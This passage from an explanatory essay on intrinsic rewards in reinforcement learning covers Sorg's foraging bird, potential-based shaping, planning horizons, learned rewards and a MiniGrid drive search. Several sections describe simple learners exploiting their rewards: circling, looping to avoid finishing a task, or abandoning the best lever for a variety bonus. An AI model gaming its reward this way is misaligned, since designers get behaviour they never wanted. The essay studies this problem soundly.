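Sorg and colleagues then put the same kind of bird in a world where a giant fan occupies one cell on the direct route and always blows away from the worm. In that cell, the bird's move fails 95% of the time and the wind carries it backwards. The bird models its next location as independent of the worm's, so it cannot represent a wind whose direction depends on where the worm is. With the objective reward, the bird tries to push through the fan, although walking round is faster.

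| Internal reward | Weights on eating, error and novelty | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy world, worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the Dark Room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the Windy world | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
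| Best behaviour that avoids the trap | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

A new search raised the score in the Windy world from 0.0335 to 0.0806. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the rewards, the Dark Room reward still scored 0.0782 in the Windy world, and the Windy reward did as well in the Dark Room as the reward found there.

The swap worked because the error term responds to wrong predictions whatever their cause. In the Dark Room the model lacks a fact about the past, and in the Windy world it lacks a link between two things the bird can see. But the worlds are similar. Both have a misleading direct route and a safe detour, and the two searches found almost the same weights. Sorg and colleagues call the result "small and preliminary". The bird's model had the same faulty structure in both worlds, so the result shows that a reward can transfer between environments for the same learner but leaves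 open whether it can transfer between learners.

### If the bird's model improved

If the bird's model kept track of which half of the dark room it was in, Sorg expects the bird would go through the room, though he did not build such an agent. The score of 0.0903 is therefore only the best for birds that avoid the room, and a more capable bird could probably beat it.

Whether the old reward would let the bird take the shortcut depends on when the model improves. If the bird has the better model from birth, its errors in the room soon average near zero, and the penalty almost disappears. If the model improves later, the bird may already have recorded a large average error for the room. With μ at 0.5 for its location, the formula and the Dark Room weights give a penalty of about 0.08 per move. The bird's usual foraging yields about 0.024 internal reward per step, so each penalised move would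 have to save more than three steps to be worthwhile.

About 22 more tries with an accurate model would bring μ down from 0.5 to 0.05 and nearly remove the penalty. But the average changes only when the bird makes the move, and the bird is avoiding the room. Novelty won't draw the bird back either, because after 100 tries the novelty term is less than 0.0005. The penalty, which was a sensible precaution while the model was inaccurate, would then do harm by keeping the bird away. This is a calculation from the published formula, and Sorg and colleagues did not test it.

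In the Windy world, the same aversion would do no harm. Even a bird that understood the fan perfectly would need about 22 attempts on average to get past it, at two steps each, while a bird that walks round eats about every 12 steps. The dark room, by contrast, is a bad route only for a bird that can't find its way through. The bird can't use the error term to distinguish these cases until it goes back and tries again. If a designer penalised the dark room itself instead of the bird's errors there, the bird would lose even that chance of correction, because the penalty would stay the same however good its model became.

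## Rewards that make up for too little time to learn

A learner with a good memory and a sound way of modelling its world still starts out knowing nothing about that world. Finding the food may take half of a short life, a delay that would hardly matter in a long one.

A learner starts at the closed end of a corridor, ten steps from food at the other end. It can step left or right, runs Q-learning with all its estimates at zero, and gets a reward only for eating. Until the first meal it has no reason to prefer either direction, and a random walk takes 110 steps on average to reach the food. The first meal raises the estimate only for the last step, and later trips gradually raise the estimates for steps closer to the start. If there were also a reward at the halfway point, the learner would reach it after about 30 steps on average, so it would start learning to walk towards the food much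 sooner.

That reward can also trap the learner. If it comes on every visit, stepping back and forth across the halfway point may bring more reward than walking on to the food. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, found this problem in a grid of three rooms with a fixed goal. When they used each cell's value under the best policy as the reward, the learner did no better than with random negative rewards. It kept returning to one cell that was not the goal, apparently because a loop of rewarding states gave more reward than finishing. The learner did well when they instead rewarded the change in value from one cell to the next, in addition to the reward for reaching the goal, because stepping back then cancels the reward for stepping forward.

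Rewarding the change in value is a case of potential-based shaping. It has the same effect as giving the learner better starting estimates, which experience later overwrites, so the help is temporary. Singh and colleagues see this as a drawback. When food appeared only in the second half of the learner's life in their boxes experiment, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its effect had lasted until then.

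### What a head start is worth

An invented example shows why the benefit of a better internal reward fades as the learner's life gets longer. Suppose a learner with a plain reward for food needs 6,000 steps to become competent, and a learner with a better internal reward needs 1,000. Each eats nothing until it is competent, then eats once every 20 steps. In a life of 10,000 steps, the first learner eats 200 meals and the second eats 450. In a life of 100,000 steps, they eat 4,700 and 4,950. The better reward adds 250 meals in both cases, which is 125% more food in the short life but about 5% more in the long one.

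If the better reward also distracts its learner slightly, so that it eats only once every 21 steps, that learner still eats far more in the short life. In any life longer than 106,000 steps, though, the learner with the plain reward eats more, because the small losses from distraction add up until they exceed the other learner's fixed head start.

Singh and colleagues say much the same about the boxes experiment, where most lives were too short for the learner to settle on the best policy. A plain fitness reward would also have led to that policy in an unchanging world, given enough time and a learning method that is sure to converge. They add that what counts is fitness over the whole life, which usually depends more on how quickly the learner improves than on the policy it finally learns.

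A bonus that shrinks with experience can give the learner the head start without the lasting harm. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng, who studied a bonus inversely proportional to the number of times the learner has tried an action in a state. With this bonus, a learner catches up with an ideal one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The bonus suits a world that doesn't change, unlike the bird's three corridors.

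### Breeding reward functions

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming to search for such rewards. This method scores a population of small computer programs, keeps the better ones, and alters and recombines their code to make new ones. Each program was a reward function, scored by the fitness of the learners that used it.

Niekum used the grid world from the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues where the learner cannot eat while thirsty. Food and water each stay in one corner for the learner's whole life, and after the learner drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues had tried a fixed list of reward values for each combination of hunger and thirst. Niekum's genetic programming search used the same two inputs but found a better reward because it could use any number.

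The result improved slightly when the reward could also depend on the learner's position. Since the food and water change corners between lives, such a reward can at most favour corners in general. Niekum also fed the programs two or four streams of random numbers, and the search slowed only a little, which suggests that the search soon stopped using them.

The fuller journal paper, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, says a reward search should be particularly useful when environments vary, when an environment changes, or when the learner's life is short. William Langdon, who catalogued the paper for a bibliography of genetic programming, noted that the gain looked slight in an unchanging world and larger when the world changed or the learners were short-lived. This fits the idea that a head start matters more when there is less time to learn.

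Dabney and Barto used the same world with lives of 70,000 steps. They started with random reward values, improved them gradually from one life to the next, and got a good reward after a little over 100 lives. It still did slightly worse than a simple reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 at all other times. Their search may not have found the best reward, but a learner that lives that long also has less to gain from a clever one.

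### Shorter foresight when data are scarce

A learner with little experience can also do better by giving less weight to the distant future. In the framework of Sorg and colleagues, the designer chooses both the learner's internal rewards and how the learner adds them up, so the learner's discount factor can differ from the designer's. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out when a lower discount factor helps.

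In their analysis, the designer judges behaviour with a discount factor γ<sub>eval</sub>, and the learner plans with its own factor γ. The learner knows the rewards but has to estimate where its actions lead, from *n* tries of each action in each state. The planning loss is the return it gives up compared with the best policy, measured from the state where the shortfall is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

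$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max} + \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π<sub>*R*,γ</sub>| is the number of policies that are best under at least one set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ.

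The left-hand term is the loss from short-sightedness, and it falls to zero when γ reaches γ<sub>eval</sub>. The right-hand term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It shrinks as data accumulate and grows with γ, partly because a far-sighted learner has more policies to choose from. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so, barring ties, the same policy is best whatever the model predicts. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be best in some world, and chance errors in the model can easily make a poor policy look good, which statisticians call overfitting.

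Take an example with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ<sub>eval</sub> = 0.99, δ = 0.05, and the maximum number of policies, 1,024. With 10,900 tries of each action in each state, the bound is as follows.

| Learner's discount factor γ | Cost of short-sightedness | Cost of a rough model | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.05 | 99.05 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
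| 0.95 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The bound is lowest at γ = 0.9. With a hundred times as much data, it would be lowest at 0.99, the designer's value. But no policy can lose more than 100 in this example, so a bound of 95 guarantees very little. The formula explains why the best γ rises with the amount of data, but measuring how much it rises requires experiments.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, again with γ<sub>eval</sub> = 0.99. The learner's data came from 5 to 50 random walks of 10 steps each, an average of 2.5 to 25 tries of each action in each state. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost every problem. Averaged over all problems, it stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 walks. At 0.65, a learner in effect looks about three steps ahead, compared with a hundred at 0.99.

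They also kept the discount factor fixed as the amount of data grew, which amounts to keeping an old setting for a learner that now knows more. A factor of 0.3 did comparatively well with little data and badly with a lot, while 0.99 did the reverse. No fixed value was best throughout. When they instead chose the factor separately for each amount of data, by testing plans made from one part of the data against the rest, the results came close to those of the best fixed value every time.

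The same pattern appeared in a planner that had a correct model but could only sample possible futures. Jiang and colleagues ran such a planner, UCT, on the RockSample benchmark with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per decision. An intermediate planning depth scored best at all three settings, and that depth increased with the number of simulations. So deepening a learner's planning without giving it more data or simulations can worsen its performance.

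### One reward for every version of a learner

So far, the best setting has changed whenever the learner changed. In their last experiment in 2010, Sorg and colleagues found a reward whose best setting stayed the same. They used Acrobot, a standard test problem, because they wanted one they had not built themselves. Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at the joint between the links. The learner has to swing the free tip more than one link's length above the fixed joint. The objective reward was −1 per step, added up over 50 attempts, so slow learning lowered the score.

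The learner used Q-learning. Because the arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, the learner could not store a separate estimate for every state. It grouped similar states with 48 overlapping grids, each of which cut every dimension it covered into *k* bins. A small *k* makes the learner generalise quickly but crudely. For each of several values of *k*, Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards made up of a constant plus a multiple of the tip's height *h*, which runs from −1 when the arm hangs straight down to 1 when it points straight up. The line is at *h* = 0.5.

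The best reward was about −0.1 + *h* at every resolution *k*. At *k* = 2 it gave no benefit, because the learner stored its estimates too coarsely to use the height. At all other resolutions this reward beat the objective reward, and from many starting points a designer would have gained more by changing the reward than by changing *k*.

Height is a useful signal however the learner stores its estimates, because the tip has to rise for the arm to succeed. The height term probably helps most by indicating which way to go before the learner has ever crossed the line, which makes up for a lack of experience. But the experiment varied only the resolution and gave every learner the same 50 attempts. Testing whether the best reward changes with more experience would require repeating the search with 500 or 5,000 attempts.

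### A learned reward in new learners

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and gave a finished reward function to learners it was not made for. The function was a neural network with a memory, which took in the learner's whole history in its current life and output a reward at each step. The learner began each life with a random policy, so only the reward function carried over from one life to the next. The researchers ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the network 200,000 times, following the gradient of the objective return over a whole life.

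In one world, called Random ABC, a 5 × 5 room holds three objects, and an episode ends when the learner reaches one of them or after 10 steps. A life lasts 50 episodes. The objects' values stay the same within a life but differ between lives. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the learner to avoid B, try A and C once each, and then return to whichever had the higher value.

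A reward that sends the learner to A helps only if the learner's life is long enough. A learner that always chooses C earns 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A takes an episode and earns zero on average, but the better of A and C is worth about 0.40 per episode on average. Over 50 episodes, trying both and keeping the better one earns about 19, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C. Over three episodes, it earns 0.65, compared with 0.75.

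In a larger world of four rooms with a hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged the learner to visit new places only until it found the goal. Standard bonuses for rarely visited or surprising states kept the learner exploring after that, which interfered with returning to the goal. Other general drives can cause too little exploration. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) analyses empowerment, which rewards the learner for being where its actions have many different and predictable results. The learner may settle in a small area that offers plenty of options and explore no further.

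Zheng and colleagues then tested the Random ABC reward in three new kinds of learner, and it worked in all of them. One had its controls reversed, so that left meant right and up meant down. Another had four extra actions for moving diagonally. The third used Q-learning, whereas the search had used actor-critic learners, which adjust their policy directly with the help of a value estimate. Zheng and colleagues say the reward worked with the changed actions because the network rewards changes in the state, regardless of which action produced them.

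For comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained two systems that pass on a policy instead of a reward. One of them, RL², is a network whose memory spans the learner's whole life, and it outperformed the learned reward as long as nothing about the learner changed. When the controls were reversed, both systems did poorly because they had learned which buttons to press. Zheng and colleagues describe a policy as knowledge of how to behave and a reward as knowledge of what to aim for. A learner given only a reward has to work out the behaviour for itself, which takes time but lets it adapt to a new body.

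These tests show that a reward can still work for learners other than the one it was made for, but they are narrow. They took place in one small room, and only the learner with diagonal moves was clearly more capable than the original. Those moves shortened its walks but gave it no new way to earn the reward. Zheng and colleagues also did not search for a new reward for each new learner, so a re-optimised reward might have done better still. Such tests have remained scarce, although a 2026 experiment transferred drives found by a search.

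### Facts about the world and patches for the learner

The best discount factor changed with the learner's data, while the best Acrobot reward stayed the same at every resolution. This difference makes sense if a reward can both encode a fact about the environment, such as that the tip has to rise, and compensate for a weakness of the learner, such as a tendency to overfit. Singh and colleagues anticipated this in 2010 when they proposed that a reward search picks up regularities both in the environments and in how those environments interact with the learner's make-up. Both are the same in every life during the search, so the search can't separate them and returns a single reward that may contain some of each.

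A designer can distinguish a reward that supplies a fact about the world from one that patches a weakness in the learner by changing the learner and the world separately. A patch loses its purpose once the learner no longer has the weakness, while a fact stays useful to any learner that hasn't yet discovered it. A change in the world may make the fact false but leave the patch working. The bird's aversion to places where its model fails was a patch, and it worked in both the dark room and the windy world. A reward for height gives an Acrobot learner a fact about its task, and would be useless if the task were to keep the tip low.

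The reward from Random ABC contains both a fact about the room and a patch for the learner's limits. The fact is that B never gives a positive reward. The patch keeps track of whether the learner has already tried A and C, because an ordinary reinforcement learner cannot carry that information from one episode to the next. The patch still worked for the Q-learner and the learners with new controls because they had the same limit. RL² keeps its own record of its whole lifetime, so it would not need the patch. Nobody trained such a learner on the old reward to see whether it did any harm.

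In another of their worlds, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the learner's current habit a few episodes before each swap, which made the learner quicker to change. Because the reward had this schedule built into it, it would be out of date in a world with a different schedule and would disrupt a learner that was doing well.

Even a fact that stays true can cause trouble when the designer builds it into a reward. The Acrobot reward of −0.1 + *h* is positive whenever the tip is higher than 0.1, and an attempt ends only when the tip passes 0.5. The learner did not discount future rewards, so if it learned to keep the tip between those two heights, it would collect a positive reward on every step until it finished. I infer this from the published formula; Sorg and colleagues did not report any such behaviour, and the arm's motor may be too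 weak for it. But a beginner could not have done it at any resolution, so nothing in the search would have penalised it.

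## What an old reward does inside a stronger learner

The Acrobot reward could trap only a learner skilled enough to hold the arm between the two heights. Other carried-over rewards do little harm however skilled the learner becomes. Some bonuses fade with experience. Potential-based shaping keeps adding reward, but the additions cancel along any path, so the best policy stays the same. If a bonus neither fades nor cancels, a learner that becomes good at collecting it may neglect what the designer wants.

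Sorg makes a similar distinction in his survey of earlier work. Shaping rewards and count-based bonuses are meant to speed up learning, and both eventually leave the learner pursuing the designer's goals. He chose the recency bonus, by contrast, to change the learner's behaviour permanently, because a forgetful bird that follows the objective reward never forages well, however long it lives.

### Bonuses that fade

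Suppose a bird on the 3 × 3 grid gives the same weight to food as to a count-based novelty bonus of 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of times it has already tried that action in that cell. If we ignore hunger and the worm, there are 45 combinations of cell and action. A bird that spreads 200,000 steps evenly over them collects about 404 in novelty bonuses over its life, or 0.002 per step. A bird with full memory eats 0.1153 worms per step, so food gives more than fifty times as much reward. By the end of the bird's life, the bonus for each action is only about 0.0002.

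The novelty bonus fades only if the world runs out of new things. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small map where new things never run out. A goal at the top gives a reward of 1 for every step the learner spends there, and a corridor at the bottom contains dots that always look new because they move to random places at the start of each episode. A learner with a novelty bonus was drawn to the corridor and did worse than one that had only the task reward. On 61 Atari games, the same bonus gave no consistent benefit, and the learner with it had a 49% chance of outscoring the learner without it. The learner with the bonus did much better in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, and much worse in James Bond.

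Whether the bonus fades also depends on how the learner tells situations apart. If a designer upgrades the learner so that its state includes its entire history, it never meets the same state twice, so every count stays at zero and the bonus stays at 1. In a task that never ends, this constant bonus doesn't affect the learner's choices. But if finishing the task stops the bonus, the learner has a reason to put off finishing.

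### Payments that cancel

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal and added a small reward for moving toward it. According to Sorg, the bicycle rode in circles because it received the bonus when heading toward the goal and no penalty when heading away.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns the discounted change in potential:

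$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the bicycle moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back. With γ = 0.99, the first move gives a reward of 0.99. The second gives a reward of −1, which one step of discounting reduces to −0.99, so the rewards for the round trip sum to zero.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, the discounted payments are

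$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)]$$

The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the ends remain, and for a path of *H* steps the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, so the added reward over an endless path is −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can rely on this guarantee only if the added reward has the potential-based form.

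For a Q-learner, adding a potential has the same effect as changing its initial estimates. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(*s*) added to all its estimates for state *s*. Given the same experiences, both learners change their estimates by the same amount at every step, so their estimates always differ by Φ(*s*). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, they also choose actions in the same way. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the learner may take exponentially long to find a goal.

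### The ideal potential

In 2011, Sorg and colleagues used the same sum to prove that a potential has the same effect on a planner's choices as a leaf-evaluation heuristic, which is an estimate of future reward added where planning stops. A planner of depth *H* that receives shaping rewards adds γ<sup>*H*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*H*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) to the value of each plan, while one that uses Φ as its leaf evaluation adds γ<sup>*H*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*H*</sub>). These amounts differ by Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which is the same for every plan that starts from the present state, so both planners rank their plans in the same order.

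The ideal choice for Φ is *V*\*, the value function of the best policy. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the return from taking action *a* first and following the best policy afterwards. A planner that looks only one step ahead then gives each action the value

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the planner always acts optimally. A planner of depth 5 or 50 also acts optimally, because its leaf evaluation correctly accounts for everything beyond its horizon. An unlimited planner acts optimally without the added reward, and adding it doesn't change its choices. With a correct model and exactly calculated expected returns, a designer could give this reward to a one-step planner and never have to change it.

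### Where the guarantee runs out

A designer, however, can write down *V*\* only after solving the task. In practice the potential is a guess, and a wrong guess can mislead a planner with limited depth. Suppose a planner with γ = 0.99 comes to a fork with no way back. The left branch offers real rewards with a discounted total of 1, all within the planner's reach, and the potential is 0 everywhere on it. The right branch leads to a state with no real reward, where the designer has mistakenly set the potential to 2. Ignoring a constant common to both branches, the planner values the left at 1 and the right at 2 × 0.99<sup>*H*</sup>, where *H* is its depth. It goes right at every depth up to 68 and left from depth 69 on. An unlimited planner avoids this mistake, but increasing a planner's depth from 10 to 50 does not correct it.

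The payments also stop cancelling if the designer raises the learner's discount factor as its data accumulate. Suppose the shaping reward still uses the old factor γ<sub>old</sub>, while the learner now discounts by γ<sub>new</sub>. The sum then leaves a remainder, which has the same effect as an extra reward of

$$(\gamma_{old} - \gamma_{new})\,\Phi(s')$$

on every arrival in a state *s′*. If the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the remainder is −0.09Φ(*s′*). A state with a potential of 10 now costs the learner 0.9 each time it arrives there, so a reward meant to attract the learner to good states begins to repel it. The designer can prevent this by recalculating the shaping reward with the new factor.

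Even a perfect potential corrects only for the planner's limited depth. In the 2011 paper, Sorg and colleagues tested planners with other faults in mazes of 25 cells, eight of them pits, where moves went sideways 20% of the time. The planner estimated the result of each action from only two sampled outcomes, and since it always picked the action that looked best, it tended to pick actions with lucky samples. Looking further ahead compounded these errors. With *V*\* as the leaf evaluation, which is what the ideal added reward provides, a planner of depth 3 did worse than one of depth 1.

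Unrestricted rewards, which could assign any number to any move, did better than leaf evaluations in these mazes and came close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested. They can reward two paths to the same place differently, which a potential can't do because its values between the start and end of a path cancel. In Othello, Sorg found a similar advantage for a planner that looked 16 moves ahead, but none at 2 moves and no clear one at 32. Since he tuned the rewards separately for each depth, these results don't show whether an unrestricted reward would still work after an upgrade.

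### Why a potential cannot stand in for memory

A potential that depends only on what the learner currently sees does not help the bird that forgets where it has looked. Suppose a designer assigns a potential to each view the bird can have. Because the bird plans without limit, it calculates that the added rewards cancel along every plan and shift every plan's value by the same amount. It therefore makes the same choices as it would with the objective reward alone, and keeps returning to the same empty corridor.

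The designer could give a corridor's end a high potential because it sometimes holds food, but can't make that potential drop after a recent visit. The recency bonus does depend on recent visits, and it rewards the bird for continuing to go round the grid, which a forgetful bird needs to do. Potential-based shaping rules out any lasting gain from such loops.

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) offer a partial solution by letting the potential depend on the learner's whole history. For the bird, such a potential might be the number of corridor ends it has checked since its last meal. They prove that a potential of this kind doesn't change which way of learning and acting is best on average over the environments the learner might face.

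Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea with an outer loop that trained a network to play a gambling game. Each game gave the network ten pulls on two levers, one that paid out 90% of the time and one that paid out 10%. Without help, early versions of the network switched levers too much, so the researchers counted the pulls of whichever lever had paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, the network improved faster and still reached the best strategy. When they gave the count directly as a reward, the network learned to stick with the first lever that paid out, even when it was the 10% lever.

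The theorem is reassuring for a designer putting an old reward into a learner that can use its whole history. But it doesn't guarantee that the same potential would have helped the forgetful bird, which ignores the past when it plans.

### Bonuses that persist

A persistent bonus can help a learner early in a training run and hurt it later in the same run, as happened in another standard test problem, where a car in a valley has to reach a flag on one slope. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues added a bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. Early in training, this helped the car get further up the slopes. Later the learner found that reaching the flag ended the bonus, and it settled on driving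 back and forth without finishing.

The Acrobot reward has the same weakness. For the car, turning the distance into an ordinary potential removed the trap but also the benefit, perhaps because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back down. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back. With that potential, the car learned to reach the flag sooner and kept doing so.

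Another of their experiments tested something close to the recency bonus. A learner faced 100 levers, one of which paid 10 per pull while the rest paid nothing. One version of the learner had a potential equal to the number of different levers it had tried. It tried more levers than a learner without help, then settled on the right one. Another version received a variety bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. Entropy is zero if all ten pulls are of the same lever and highest if all ten are of different levers. This learner found the winning lever but kept leaving it to pull others.

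Always pulling the winning lever gives a reward of 10 per step and no bonus. Rotating through ten levers, one of them the winner, gives an average reward of 1 per step and a bonus of about 23, if the entropy is defined with natural logarithms. The learner therefore earned more of its own reward by repeatedly leaving the winning lever, and a perfectly skilled learner would do the same.

### The recency bonus in a bird with full memory

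The best internal reward for the forgetful bird gave eating a weight of 0.147 and recency a weight of 0.989. With those weights, one meal adds about as much reward as replacing an action last taken 5 steps ago with one last taken 20 steps ago, since 0.989 × (1/5 − 1/20) = 0.148.

Suppose a designer gives this reward to a bird that remembers everything, plans without limit and can foresee how its bonuses will change. If the bird foraged as well as possible, it would eat 0.1153 worms per step and receive a food reward of 0.147 × 0.1153 = 0.017 per step. The recency bonus can give it almost 0.989 per step, nearly sixty times as much.

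That comparison overstates the incentive to chase the recency bonus, because a forager keeps moving and collects much of the bonus anyway. An efficient forager never bumps into walls or bites at empty cells, so it uses only 22 combinations of what it sees and what it does. However evenly it spaces them, its recency bonus can't average more than 0.989 × (1 − 1/22) = 0.944 per step. The bird could collect a larger bonus by taking every action in every cell, including the useless ones, in a fixed round of 45 steps. This is possible because the bird can reverse every move, and bites and blocked moves leave it where it was. Since each action in each cell comes up once every 45 steps, the bonus is at least 0.989 × (1 − 1/45) = 0.967 per step.

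| Behaviour | Worms per step | Internal reward from food | Internal reward from recency | Total internal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible foraging | 0.1153 | 0.017 | at most 0.944 | at most 0.961 |
| Fixed round of all 45 actions | at most 0.067 | at most 0.010 | at least 0.967 | at least 0.967 |

The round would earn more internal reward even if the bird never ate. The bird takes one bite at the end of each corridor, so it eats at most three worms every 45 steps, or about 0.067 per step. That is little more than half of what the best forager eats, and less than the 0.0745 worms per step that the forgetful bird ate with the same reward.

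These figures are calculated from the published weights and the layout of the grid, and nobody has run the experiment. They show that the best foraging is no longer the best behaviour under the internal reward, but they don't show what the bird would do instead. It might find a compromise that earns more internal reward than either row of the table and provides more meals than the fixed round. The difference between the two rows is also small, so only a learner that was very good at maximising its reward would act on it. Still, food would supply less than 2% of the bird's internal reward, and a strong optimiser would organise its behaviour mainly around recency.

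The forgetful bird couldn't plan a round that kept every bonus high, because Sorg and colleagues designed its planner to treat the current bonuses as fixed while it looked ahead. These figures don't predict what would happen if the bird got a better memory but kept the old planner.

### Why more skill does not always help

Better memory and planning can make the bird forage worse, even though it could still do everything it did before.

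A stronger learner still chooses its behaviour by its internal reward. Having more options can raise the highest internal return available but never lower it, and a learner that reliably finds the maximum will get that return. If the new behaviour scores higher on both rewards, the objective return rises too. If it scores higher on the internal reward but lower on the objective one, the learner switches to it and the designer gets a lower objective return.

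Sorg's worm-and-fish example shows both effects. A quicker learner with the reward that favours worms and penalises fish would find the worms sooner and waste fewer steps. The designer would gain, because eating a worm is better than wandering under both the designer's reward and the learner's. But that gain is limited to one worm per step. To do better, the learner would have to fish, which the designer's reward favours but its own penalises, so extra skill would only make it more reliable at avoiding fish.

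A cleverer learner might also work out that its designer wanted worms eaten and added the recency bonus only to compensate for a poor memory. Knowing this wouldn't change how much reward the bonus gives. A learner that maximises its internal reward would use the knowledge only where it helped to collect more of that reward.

The harm also doesn't have to grow steadily with skill. The mistaken potential at the fork misled every planner up to depth 68 and none that planned deeper, while the recency bonus would lead the bird away from good foraging only once it could plan the full round. A designer therefore can't use the results of a small upgrade to judge how much harm a larger one would do.

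## Shortcuts the reward search never saw

A drive that worked well during a reward search can fail when the learner gains an action the search never offered. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a set of drives, froze the winner, then gave the learner one new button. The search took 1,560 training runs and the final tests another 340. Metoyer published the search rules and the planned tests before any search results existed, so the main comparisons could not have been picked afterwards.

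### Drives built from four needs

The learner lives in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, and sees only a 7 × 7 patch of cells. It learns by PPO, a widely used model-free method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. It has four needs, each tied to an event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. Every need starts an episode at 0.5. At each step, need *h*<sub>k</sub> grows by its refill rate *g*<sub>k</sub>. If its event happens, *e*<sub>k</sub> is 1 and the need falls by its relief *s*<sub>k</sub>:

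$$h_k \leftarrow \text{clip}(h_k + g_k - s_k e_k,\; 0,\; 1)$$

The clip keeps the need between 0 and 1. The total drive is a weighted sum of the squared needs, and the learner gets a reward whenever the total falls:

$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

This comes on top of the task reward, which is close to 1 for finishing quickly and 0 for failing.

The search set a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each need, twelve numbers in all. Metoyer drew 120 candidates at random and generated another 120 with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples more and more around its best candidates so far. Metoyer used each candidate to train six learners for about 2 million steps each, three on DoorKey-8x8 and three on UnlockPickup. Both tasks require the learner to fetch a key and open a door. The score was the success rate averaged over all of training, so learning early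 raised it. Metoyer then repeated the training for the three best candidates from each method with fresh random seeds and kept one winner per method.

In the CMA-ES winner, only the need for new views refills. The first pickup, the first drop and the first toggle each reduce their own need to zero for the rest of the episode. Pickups have a weight of 0.632, so the first one gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158 and later ones give nothing.

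Metoyer tested both winners on the two training tasks and on KeyCorridorS3R2, which the search had never used. The table gives the average score of 20 learners in each case.

| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new task) | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Task reward and a novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Drives found by random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
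| Drives found by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

The searched drives helped a great deal on the new task, KeyCorridorS3R2, but the hand-designed drives did better. Metoyer had set the hand-designed drives to respond only to picking up the key and opening the locked door in that task. On UnlockPickup, where they responded to any pickup and any door, they did much worse than the searched drives. KeyCorridorS3R2 has several doors, and Metoyer suggests that the learner with the searched drives used up its toggling reward on an ordinary door before reaching the locked one. Metoyer did not test this explanation, and the hand-designed drives also differed in that their need to open the door refilled.

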